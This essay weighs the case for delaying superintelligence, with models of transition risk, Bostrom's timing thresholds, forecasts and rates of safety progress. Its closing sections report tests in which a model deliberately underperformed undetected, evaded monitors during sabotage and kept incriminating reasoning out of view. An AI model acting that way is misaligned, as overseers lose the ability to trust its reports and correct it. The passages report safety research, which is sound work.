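# Delaying advanced AI when catastrophe is likely, and what longer timelines mean for safety strategy

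## The question and the terms it needs

Most AI safety research deals with how to build advanced AI without a disaster, while a smaller body of work deals with when to build it. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) observed that earlier researchers had mostly tried to predict when advanced AI would arrive, as if the date were fixed, and had paid less attention to which date would be best.

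Suppose a company has a superintelligence ready to run, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work. Nobody knows how to make it pursue goals that people would endorse, and the best available estimate (invented here for illustration) is a 60% chance that running it ends in catastrophe. A government can let the company go ahead now or make it wait ten years. During the delay, safety researchers may make the system less dangerous, and everyone alive gets up to ten more years of ordinary life. But some people will die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and the world stays exposed to dangers it might have removed, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Should the government make the company wait?

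An AI timeline is the time from now until AI can do essentially all intellectual work. Superintelligence would come after that point. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow.

Launch is the moment when someone puts superintelligence to use at scale. Treating it as a single moment is a simplification. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concedes that there may instead be a series of gradual advances and deployments, but he expects the trade-off to have the same structure. That seems right for a fast takeoff. In a slow one, some of the benefit and danger comes before any identifiable launch, and the government in the example faces many small decisions instead of one large one.

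An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described a ruined planet where people can never again be more than foragers, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. Humans can therefore survive an existential catastrophe, and in some of the AI outcomes that people fear, they live on but lose control of their future for good.

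The doom scenario is the assumption that superintelligence, built soon, would more likely than not cause such a catastrophe. The 60% in the example satisfies it, as does the far more pessimistic position of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) treats catastrophe as almost certain. Someone can accept the assumption and still think that a superintelligence launched in 2060 would be fairly safe. The case for waiting is clearest for a person who holds both views.

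Whether the wait is worth it also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only people who already exist matter. An 85-year-old with heart disease has a strong interest in an early launch if it might cure her, while a healthy child has much less to lose by waiting. On an impersonal view, possible future people count too. Extinction would then mean the loss of the eight billion people now alive and every generation that might have followed, so a small change in its probability can outweigh many other considerations. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes the person-affecting view throughout. He says in a note to the online version that he set the impersonal analysis aside for length, and that a verdict on the best timeline all things considered would need factors he left out.

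### Risks that build up and risks that come at once

A state risk is the risk of being in a vulnerable condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid large enough to end civilisation could strike in any year, so the chance of a strike by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. If the yearly probability of existential catastrophe is h, the probability of at least one catastrophe in t years is 1 − (1 − h)^t. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses an h of 0.1% for illustration. At that rate, the risk is about 1% over ten years and about 9.5% over a century.

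By contrast, the world runs the whole risk from a first superintelligence at once, when someone launches it. Until then, the unused system adds nothing to the total risk, leaving aside theft and escape. This is a transition risk, written r. In McAleese's account, total risk stops rising after the launch, because either the catastrophe has happened or a superintelligence that shares human aims is powerful enough to prevent all the others.

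The last step is an assumption. The invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, but it left behind a yearly risk that rises and falls with politics. If superintelligence similarly led to several rival systems, none able to protect everybody, a successful launch would replace one state risk with another, and there would be less reason to hurry.

Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from "step risks" in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Ord took up the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* but preferred the clearer name "transition risk". The idea is slightly older than either book, since the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* points to an essay by Nick Beckstead from July 2013. The same entry pairs natural dangers with state risk and man-made ones with transition risk, and infers that most existential risk comes from moving to new states.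 The pairing is loose, because the risk of nuclear war is man-made but accumulates year by year, much like the risk of an asteroid impact.

There is a standing reason to get out of a dangerous state quickly. No such presumption holds for a transition, in either direction: humanity's odds improve with waiting only if r falls in the meantime, and falls by enough. The rate of safety progress, λ, is the proportion by which r falls with each year of waiting. At a λ of 10%, the 60% risk in the example drops to 54% after one year and to about 21% after ten. Writing r₀ for the risk of a launch now and r₁₀ for the risk of a launch in ten years, someone who cares only about whether humanity comes through should choose the wait if

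(1 − h)^10 × (1 − r₁₀) > 1 − r₀.

The left side is the chance of surviving ten years of other dangers and then the launch, and the right side is the chance of surviving a launch today. On a person-affecting view, the decision also depends on who will still be alive in ten years and how long they would live after either choice, which the inequality leaves out.

### Learning of a longer timeline and causing one

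"Longer timelines" can mean two things. A forecaster may learn that AI is harder to build than she thought and so expect it later, or somebody may act so that AI arrives later than it otherwise would. People easily switch from one meaning to the other when arguing, because both involve a later date.

Forecasters often revise their timelines as they learn more. FutureSearch has charted how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast for a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, pushed their dates back during 2025 and pulled them forward again in early 2026, after rapid progress at the AI company Anthropic. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. These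 revisions changed the forecasters' beliefs about the world, though not the date AI will arrive, and with them their view of leverage, which is how much good a given unit of effort does if AI arrives at a given date.

Learning that advanced AI is hard to build also tends to change other expectations. If it is hard because current methods stop improving, the first superintelligence will probably rely on methods that nobody has invented yet, and safety research on today's models will transfer to it less well. McAleese similarly says that research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to be relevant if timelines are short. Someone who learns that the timeline is longer may therefore gain ten years but lose some confidence in the safety work already done.

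Deliberately delaying AI doesn't make it harder to build. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its own forecasters think superintelligence could come a good deal sooner, so governments or companies would have to cause the delay, and their actions would have other effects. One option is a pause, meaning a deliberate halt to training or deployment. During a pause, chips may accumulate and algorithms may improve, and this overhang could allow a sudden jump in ability when the pause ends. Some developers may also ignore the pause. If timelines are longer simply because AI turns out to be hard to build, these side effects don't arise.

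Even specialists have conflated the two. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had never been clear whether its forecasts allowed for government slowdowns. Its supplementary notes implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed that they did not. The project now forecasts only what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so its forecasts exclude caused delays.

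### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Four groups give a fair picture of the range. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, polled attendees in February, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a broader panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). The other two groups are the AI Futures Project and the forecasting group Sentinel.

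| Who, in 2026 | Milestone | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, February | AI that can fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | None | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
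| The same panel, superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Sentinel | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | No slowdown and no catastrophe | 2039 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, first quarter | Automated coder | Not clearly stated at the time | Mid-2028 |

Some of the spread comes from differences in what is being forecast. An automated coder should arrive before AI that can do every kind of office work. The summit's definition includes physical jobs, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates if it had been limited to intellectual work. The institute's median of 2050 applies only if a majority of its panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists, which its median expert gives an 80% chance. If the remaining 20% is included, the chance that such AI has arrived reaches one half somewhere between 2050 and 2065 (a rough combination of the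 panel's medians).

Much of the disagreement is still real, and there is some evidence that the institute's panel expects progress to be slower than it is. Its experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a model from Anthropic.

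The newest of these forecasts is the AI Futures Project's August update, which moved its dates slightly earlier. The project estimates that AI progress is running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, one of the update's three authors, is not confident in that date and gives the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

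Estimates of catastrophe are harder to compare. The summit attendees' median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%. The mean was 34%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The attendees chose this work largely because the danger worried them, and the organisers invited them to a meeting about it, so their answers are weak evidence of opinion among AI researchers at large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Such a disaster need not be existential, whereas the summit estimate includes permanent disempowerment even if nobody dies. The median expert puts the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid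 and 2% if it is slow.

Going by overall estimates, the doom scenario is a minority position even among people who work on these dangers. But overall estimates already allow for the safety research and regulation that people expect before superintelligence arrives, so they differ from estimates of r for a launch today. McAleese noticed that Ord assumed a serious safety effort in giving his figure of 10% for AI this century. McAleese's own guess for a superintelligence launched in 2022 was 50%. A summit attendee who answered 25% could therefore consistently expect doom from a launch tomorrow.

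These surveys don't directly measure the value of delay. At the summit, people with shorter timelines tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and it compares different people's beliefs rather than showing how the risk would change if somebody moved the date. The institute's survey comes closer, because its experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. But in the slow scenario AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The ratio therefore mixes the effect of extra time with everything else that would have to be true of a world in which AI progressed slowly. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both gave a reason that bears directly on a deliberate delay: fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.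 The survey doesn't show how much of the fivefold difference comes from that.

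## What a delay is worth if the risk stays the same

Suppose waiting makes superintelligence no safer, so λ is zero. In the earlier example, the government then chooses between a 60% chance of catastrophe now and the same 60% chance in ten years. It still has a reason to wait, because if the launch is going to kill everyone, most of the people it kills get ten more years of life first. This reason doesn't depend on how safety research works, but the government must also consider the launches that would have gone well, since a delay postpones those too.

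In the simplest calculations, the catastrophe has probability x and kills everyone immediately. The transition risk r is broader because it includes existential catastrophes that people can survive.

### The price of a day

A back-of-envelope estimate from the effective altruism movement values each day of delay at about half a billion dollars. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, has estimated that another $300 million in donations would save about 30,000 lives. That is $10,000 a life, or roughly 50 cents per day of life if the people saved live another 55 years. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everybody in a world of roughly ten billion people, delaying its launch by one day gains a billion days of life in expectation. At 50 cents each, those days are worth about $500 million.

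Donors can currently buy somebody else a day of life for 50 cents because cheap ways to prevent deaths, such as bed nets against malaria, still lack money. That price doesn't measure what the day is worth to the person who lives it. People in rich countries pay far more to prolong their own lives or a relative's. At $1,000 a day, the same one-day delay would be worth a trillion dollars.

The lower figure is still useful to a donor who is open to any cause, because she can use it to estimate how cheap delay must be to do more good per dollar than bed nets. But nobody offers a day of delay for half a billion dollars. If many projects did, they would compete for limited charitable money, and donors could hold out for a better deal than 50 cents.

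A more serious problem is that the estimate includes the 10% of cases in which the launch kills everyone but leaves out the 90% in which it succeeds.

Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day. If a successful launch would have saved all of these people, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a one-day delay loses 153,000 lives in expectation. The delay also gives about eight billion people one more day of life if the launch would have killed them, an expected gain of 800 million days. The loss equals the gain if each person saved would have lived about another 14 years. If superintelligence would give them longer than that, the delay loses more life than it gains, however highly one values a day.

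New treatments would take time to arrive, since even a superintelligence might have to test them on people. This lag mostly changes which people would die because of a delayed launch, and has less effect on how many. If cures come eight years after launch, then launching one day later still brings them one day later, and a day's worth of people die who would otherwise have lived.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

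Bostrom first considers only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it.

He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. If that risk never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). Launching now therefore gives more expected years than never launching if

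(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch raised remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

If the yearly death rate is m0 before the launch and m1 after it, launching now beats never launching when x is below 1 − m1/m0. Bostrom also considers that life might be better after the launch. If it were twice as good, the 33% threshold would rise to 67%, while the 97% threshold would rise only slightly.

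Never launching is an extreme form of delay, and Bostrom's treatment of shorter delays mostly assumes that the risk falls with time. He doesn't separately work out the threshold for a delay at constant risk, but it follows from his assumptions. Take a delay of one year:

- With probability x, the launch would have killed everyone, and the delay gains each person a year.
- With probability 1 − x, the launch would have succeeded. People spend the year at the higher death rate, so an extra fraction m0 − m1 of them die, and each loses an average of 1/m1 years.

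The delay gains life overall if

x > (1 − x) × (m0 − m1)/m1,

which simplifies to x > 1 − m1/m0. A more exact calculation, with deaths spread through the year, gives the same condition for a delay of any length.

These thresholds are the same as those for the go/no-go decision. With 1,400 years at stake, a one-year delay gains one year if the launch would have been fatal and loses about 34 years if it would have succeeded, so it is worthwhile only if catastrophe is more than about 34 times as likely as success. With 60 years at stake, the delay loses only half a year if the launch would have succeeded, so a risk above one in three justifies it.

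Anyone still alive after a year of waiting faces the same risk and the same death rates as before. If waiting the first year was worthwhile, so is waiting the second, and every year after that. On these assumptions, the best choice is to launch at once or never, so a constant risk cannot justify a ten-year pause followed by a launch.

Real death rates rise with age, which changes the result. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a year, provided that a later superintelligence could still make her young again. If the launch carries a constant 60% risk of catastrophe, she does best to wait until her yearly risk of dying reaches about 0.18%, which in most rich countries happens in her forties. On the same assumptions, an 80-year-old should want the launch today. A limited delay can therefore be best for some people even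 if it makes AI no safer.

The constant rate also overstates how many people die now. Forty years of remaining life implies a death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is a little under 0.8% of the population a year. With the actual rate, and 1,400 years at stake, the threshold for a short delay falls from 97% to about 91%. The threshold would rise again during a long delay, as the people now alive grew older.

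### How much depends on the length of life

The government in the example faces a 60% risk. A delay that leaves this risk unchanged loses life-years if people could expect more than 100 years of further life after a successful launch of superintelligence, and gains life-years if they could expect less.

The table gives the threshold for other lengths of life, calculated from the inequality above with Bostrom's 40 years as the alternative. Its last column applies a discount of 3% a year, the middle of the three rates Bostrom uses, so that a year of life counts for less the further off it is. (This adds 3% to both death rates in the formula.)

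| Average remaining life after a successful launch | Delay gains if x is above (all years count equally) | Delay gains if x is above (3% discount) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 100 years | 60% | 27% |
| 400 years | 90% | 41% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 10,000 years | 99.6% | 45% |

Nobody has evidence that would settle which row to use. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, Bostrom told an interviewer that 1,200 to 1,400 years may be "a quite conservative lower bound", but neither the interview nor his paper includes clinical evidence that such lifespans are possible. He considers the figure cautious because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, which kill many of the young adults in his baseline. His reasoning makes sense if ageing can be stopped, but otherwise the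 first two rows are closer to the truth.

The choice of discount rate matters just as much. At a 60% risk and a life expectancy of 1,400 years, a person who counts all her future years equally should want the launch now, while a person who discounts them at 3% should want to wait. At that rate, even an endless life would justify launching now only if the risk were below about 45%. But 3% is a steep rate to apply to one's own life. It makes a year lived 50 years from now worth less than a quarter as much as a year lived today, just because it comes later.

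Bostrom's basic model also treats a catastrophe as no worse than death. Some feared AI futures are worse, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If the bad outcome were as bad for people as a 1,400-year life is good, the highest tolerable risk would drop from 97% to just under 49%, even with no discounting. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the tolerable risk of misalignment.

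Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to judging the gamble by expected years of life. He guesses, without citing a survey, that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think the question mad. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left, which suggests that most of us don't just maximise expected years.

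One explanation is that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Bostrom's later calculations include this effect, using an estimate of its strength from health economics. Applied to the go/no-go choice, that estimate is enough to explain why people refuse the coin flip, but it lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%. The refusal Haggstrom predicts would need another explanation. Perhaps people doubt they would really get the long life, or they care about things the model leaves out, such as their children's lives and whether humanity survives.

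Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. On that reading, a 97% chance of killing everyone is exactly as good as certainly killing 97% of people and giving the rest 1,400 years of life. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, even though it, unlike the first, guarantees that some people survive.

Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched. Consent is a separate requirement, which a gain in average life expectancy doesn't meet. The 97% is best understood as the level of risk at which a launch stops adding to average life expectancy. A risk of 96% is below that level, but that is far from enough reason to accept it.

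### Postponing a certain catastrophe

If the launch is certain to kill everyone whenever it happens, nobody loses a cure by waiting, so delay adds life-years whatever lifespans we assume. Even so, some people don't want the delay.

The online essay *Guys I might be an e/acc* ("e/acc" is short for "effective accelerationism", a movement in favour of rapid technological progress) counts deaths instead of years. In its main example, AI arrives in 40 years with a 10% chance of killing everyone, or in 50 years with a 5% chance if there is a ten-year pause. The example assumes that 60 million people die each year until AI arrives, and that a successful AI ends death immediately. Expected deaths are 3.2 billion without the pause and 3.4 billion with it, so the writer is weakly against the pause even though it halves the risk.

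A reader then raised the case of a pause that leaves the risk unchanged and only delays an inevitable extinction by ten years. The reader thought the extra decade was obviously worth having because it would give the world about 80 billion more years of life. Under the essay's method, the decade would only add 600 million deaths. The writer accepted that implication and preferred the earlier extinction, because a later one would mean that more people had been born only to have their lives cut short.

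Everyone now alive dies in both cases, so a delay can only postpone their deaths. If the population stays level, the 600 million additional deaths correspond to the 600 million children born during the decade, who would otherwise never have existed. These children would live about 3 billion of the 80 billion extra years, and people who already exist would live the other 77 billion. On a person-affecting view, then, the delay is plainly good. Anyone who rejects the delay must hold that bringing 600 million children into such short lives is bad enough to outweigh ten more years for almost everyone else.

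The writer soon gave up this position, saying in a later comment that he had been thinking of a growing population. If the number of people were the same, he would hardly mind whether the end came in 100 years or 200. That is still a strange result for anyone who values being alive, and it comes from counting deaths without considering when they happen. Another reader suggested counting quality-adjusted life years instead, which would avoid the problem.

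Other people dismiss the extra decade because they think time before superintelligence has little value in itself and matters only if it changes the chance of survival. One argument for this, based on the impersonal view, is that a few years of the present matter very little compared with all the lives that a good future could hold. Another is that the present may not be worth prolonging at all, given how much animals suffer on factory farms and in the wild.

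The first argument is powerful if the launch has some chance of going well, but it fails if catastrophe is certain at any date. In that case, a delay can't affect whether we reach the great future, and the only thing left to decide is whether eight billion people get ten more years. The argument from suffering does apply when doom is certain, but anyone who accepts it should also regard an early extinction as a relief, whether AI or an asteroid causes it.

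## How extra time changes the risk from AI

Most supporters of delay expect it to lower r as well as give people extra years of life before the launch, so they assume λ is above zero.

One reason is that researchers will have done more work on the problem. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety today and the field grows by 20% a year. Over ten years they would do about 26,000 researcher-years of work, half of it in the last three years. An eleventh year would add another 6,000, more than the first four years combined. These figures are illustrative, but the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, according to *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

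Adding researchers doesn't speed up every part of safety research, because some theoretical results depend on earlier ones and it takes time to discover that a promising idea is wrong. Governments also need time to hire people who can inspect AI systems and to pass laws that let them stop a launch. Meanwhile, the systems available for study become more like the one that somebody will eventually launch.

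A pause helps some kinds of safety work more than others. If developers stop training new models, theorists and lawmakers can continue their work, but researchers have no more advanced systems to study. If progress is slow without a pause, better systems keep appearing, but researchers may spend most of the extra years on systems quite unlike the final one.

### How fast the risk might fall

In 2022, McAleese estimated how quickly research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) would reduce the risk. He put the risk from a superintelligence launched that year at 50%. He thought it might have been 90% or more with no alignment work, but he went lower because researchers had already done a little. He then guessed that each further year of research would cut the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

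McAleese guessed that researchers' progress would be roughly linear over time, though he called his estimates very uncertain. Three things influenced his guess. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so returns diminish. Their numbers are growing, which speeds up progress, although each person may get less done in a bigger field. Their work also becomes more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because they can be more confident that they are experimenting on the right kind of system.

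The assumption that risk falls in a straight line is hard to defend. A fall from 50% to 49% removes a fiftieth of the remaining risk, while a fall from 2% to 1% removes half. For risk to fall by one percentage point every year, λ, the share of remaining risk removed each year, would have to climb from 2% to 50%, just as researchers reach the problems that have resisted them longest. If λ stayed at 2%, the risk would still be about 18% after 50 years. McAleese defends the straight line on the grounds that even uneven progress has an average rate. It does, but a government can't use a 50-year average to predict how much the risk will fall in the next ten years.

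He also considered an estimate within a factor of ten good enough for his purpose, which was to compare AI with other dangers whose probabilities differ by much more than that. Choosing the length of a delay requires a more precise estimate. Ten years of waiting lowers the risk only from 50% to 49% if the true rate is a tenth of his guess, but five years removes the risk if the rate is ten times his guess.

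*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a much faster rate of risk reduction. Gan, an economist, models the takeoff at one AI company, which divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. In this model, if the company put all its computing power into safety research, the monthly danger from a system of a given ability would halve every 2.9 months, a fall of about 94% a year. On McAleese's straight line, the first halving takes 25 years, roughly a hundred times as long.

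The estimates differ partly because McAleese was thinking of the field as it stood in 2022, whereas Gan assumes AI that can already do all of a leading company's software engineering, along with the company's entire stock of chips. Neither figure is a measurement. Gan chose the 2.9 months to fit judgments by the AI Futures Project, and points out that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

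We can still calculate how productive safety research would have to be. In Gan's scenario, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A regulator wants to hold the danger to about 1% a month, but will accept no more than 12 months of delay because a rival might catch up. Without protective measures, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger almost six times in 30 months (the 18-month takeoff plus the delay), or about once every five months. The real requirement is stricter, because this calculation assumes the company does only safety research, when it must also develop the AI in those 30 months. If safety research progressed at anything like McAleese's rate, a one-year delay would be far too short to meet this requirement.

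### A year gained early and a year gained late

Bostrom expects the rate of safety progress to change as AI develops. Before the final system exists, he expects moderate progress, because researchers can study its predecessors and develop general methods but don't know which algorithms it will use. After developers build the system but before they launch it, researchers can run it in confinement, look for ways to make it fail, adjust it and use it for safety research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He imagines very fast progress for a few weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. As the easier problems run out, he imagines progress returning to roughly its earlier pace for several years and finally becoming very slow.

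Each stage removes a share of the remaining risk. The table applies Bostrom's pattern to the 60% risk in the government's example, using rates invented for illustration.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in r | r at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% | 46% |
| First months with the system | 3 months | 80% | 31% |
| The following year | 1 year | 40% | 19% |
| Later years | 3 years | 5% | 16% |

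Suppose the developers would launch the system as soon as they had it, at a risk of 46%. Finishing the system a year later would lower the risk to 44%, while holding the finished system back for a year would lower it to 21%. On these figures, a year of waiting after the system is finished removes about eleven times as much risk as an extra year before.

This advantage applies only to the first year or so with the finished system. If the developers already planned to wait 15 months, they would get the rapid safety gains anyway, and one more year would lower the risk from 18.6% to 17.7% whether it came early or late. An early delay therefore looks poor mainly when compared with a late pause that might not otherwise happen. Bostrom even finds cases in which it is better to hurry through the early stage because the fast progress then starts sooner.

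A similar argument is that slowing AI down also slows alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two reasons for it: results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong systems can do some of the research themselves. They still oppose racing, which they think would make safety research less likely to succeed. The argument is a good reason to want advanced systems to study, but it does little to justify rushing from one system to the next, since a faster schedule leaves researchers less time with each.

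A year of delay just before launch is worth less if the danger begins earlier. Bostrom's calculation puts all the risk at launch, so a system does no harm while it is being tested. In Gan's model, training a stronger system and running it are both dangerous, and what researchers learn early protects everyone from then on. A late pause can't undo the risks the company has already taken. But Gan allows that later research may be more productive and less likely to go out of date, so whether an early or late pause is better depends on how large these effects are.

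Early delay also helps because computing power is growing. In Gan's scenario it quadruples every year, so a company that normally devotes half its computing power to making AI more capable could start a year late and follow the same path with only an eighth of its new total. It could use the difference for safety research throughout the takeoff. This works only if the company keeps to the old path. If it used the extra chips to go faster, they would be an overhang.

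Some preparations also take too long to leave until the final system appears. A student who starts learning about AI safety then will be little help in the first three months, and a government that only then starts drafting a law probably won't finish in time. Developers also may not delay for a year once they have the final system. Bostrom notes that the current leader is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone would soon lose its lead.

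### Whether a later AI would be a safer one

Calculations with a constant or varying λ usually assume that the risk falls, but they differ on how fast. Forethought considers whether it falls at all by comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that AI is less likely to seize control from humans in the later cases. It gives two main reasons for this besides the growth of the safety field.

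Takeoff will probably be slower if advanced AI arrives later. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to build more of them. The faster of these processes will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff is likely to be fast. Late arrival would also suggest that each improvement in AI is difficult or expensive, which would slow the takeoff too. A slow takeoff would give developers time to use weaker, trusted systems to train and monitor stronger ones, and would give governments more warning.

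The world would also know more if advanced AI arrived in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027. Researchers would have another eight to eighteen years to work on mathematics, cybersecurity, philosophy and other fields, possibly with help from AI at about its present level.

Accumulated knowledge is the only benefit of longer timelines that clearly applies to a deliberate delay. A delay doesn't make AI any harder to build, so when work resumes, the takeoff could be as fast as it would have been without the delay.

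Forethought's main counterargument is that present systems may be unusually safe. They begin by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of what people value. This should make it easier to train them to act on those values. Forethought contrasts them with an AI that learns from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft and would have no such understanding. A superintelligence built soon would probably use present methods, while one built in 2045 might not.

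Suppose, using invented numbers, that a superintelligence launched today would carry a 40% risk if it used present methods and 70% if it used new ones, and that there is a 10% chance it would use new ones. The overall risk is 43%. If a ten-year delay raised the chance of new methods to 60%, the risk would rise to 58% without safety progress. Researchers would have to reduce it by about a quarter, or 3% a year for ten years, to get back to 43%. If safety research reduces risk by 10% a year (a λ of 10%), the delay is still well worth it, but at McAleese's initial 2% it raises the overall risk. Safety research on present systems might also be of little use for new ones, which would make that reduction harder to achieve.

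However, methods can change even without a long delay. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses a "looped" version of the transformer, the standard design for language models. A looped model passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could read their models' reasoning, though they weren't necessarily claiming that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

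If those fears are right, the present methods could become less readable within a few years, and there would be less reason to hurry while they are still in use. A delay might even preserve these methods if the rules discouraged unreadable designs. But a pause that stopped large training runs and let researchers invent new designs could hasten their replacement.

Forethought thinks that, on balance, the risk from AI is quite likely to be lower on longer timelines. That seems reasonable if timelines are long because AI is hard to build. If the delay is deliberate, though, more depends on what researchers do in the meantime.

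### Whether safety research is keeping up

If AI can do safety research itself, it could raise λ much higher than human researchers could alone. The best recent test is in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers and asked them to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and a willingness to help with harmful requests.

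Five of these agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on several public tests, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

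For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements held up when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents had only one test to aim for, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the humans had one attempt and no feedback. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of it was luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison. It does show that the agents can find useful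 methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the humans.

Another experiment is closer to the situation Bostrom describes. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It raised the model's alignment score to 65%, while the released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying directly to score well on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten faults, while Anthropic's training had to deal with much more.

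Chen and colleagues worry that safety research could still fall behind capability research, which gets feedback more easily. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour, but the more serious faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Slow tests would also limit what a late pause achieves. If one useful experiment takes a month, a three-month pause allows only three in a row.

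The evidence from OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Astra is also harder to monitor. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to escape detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without getting caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in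 innocent-looking text.

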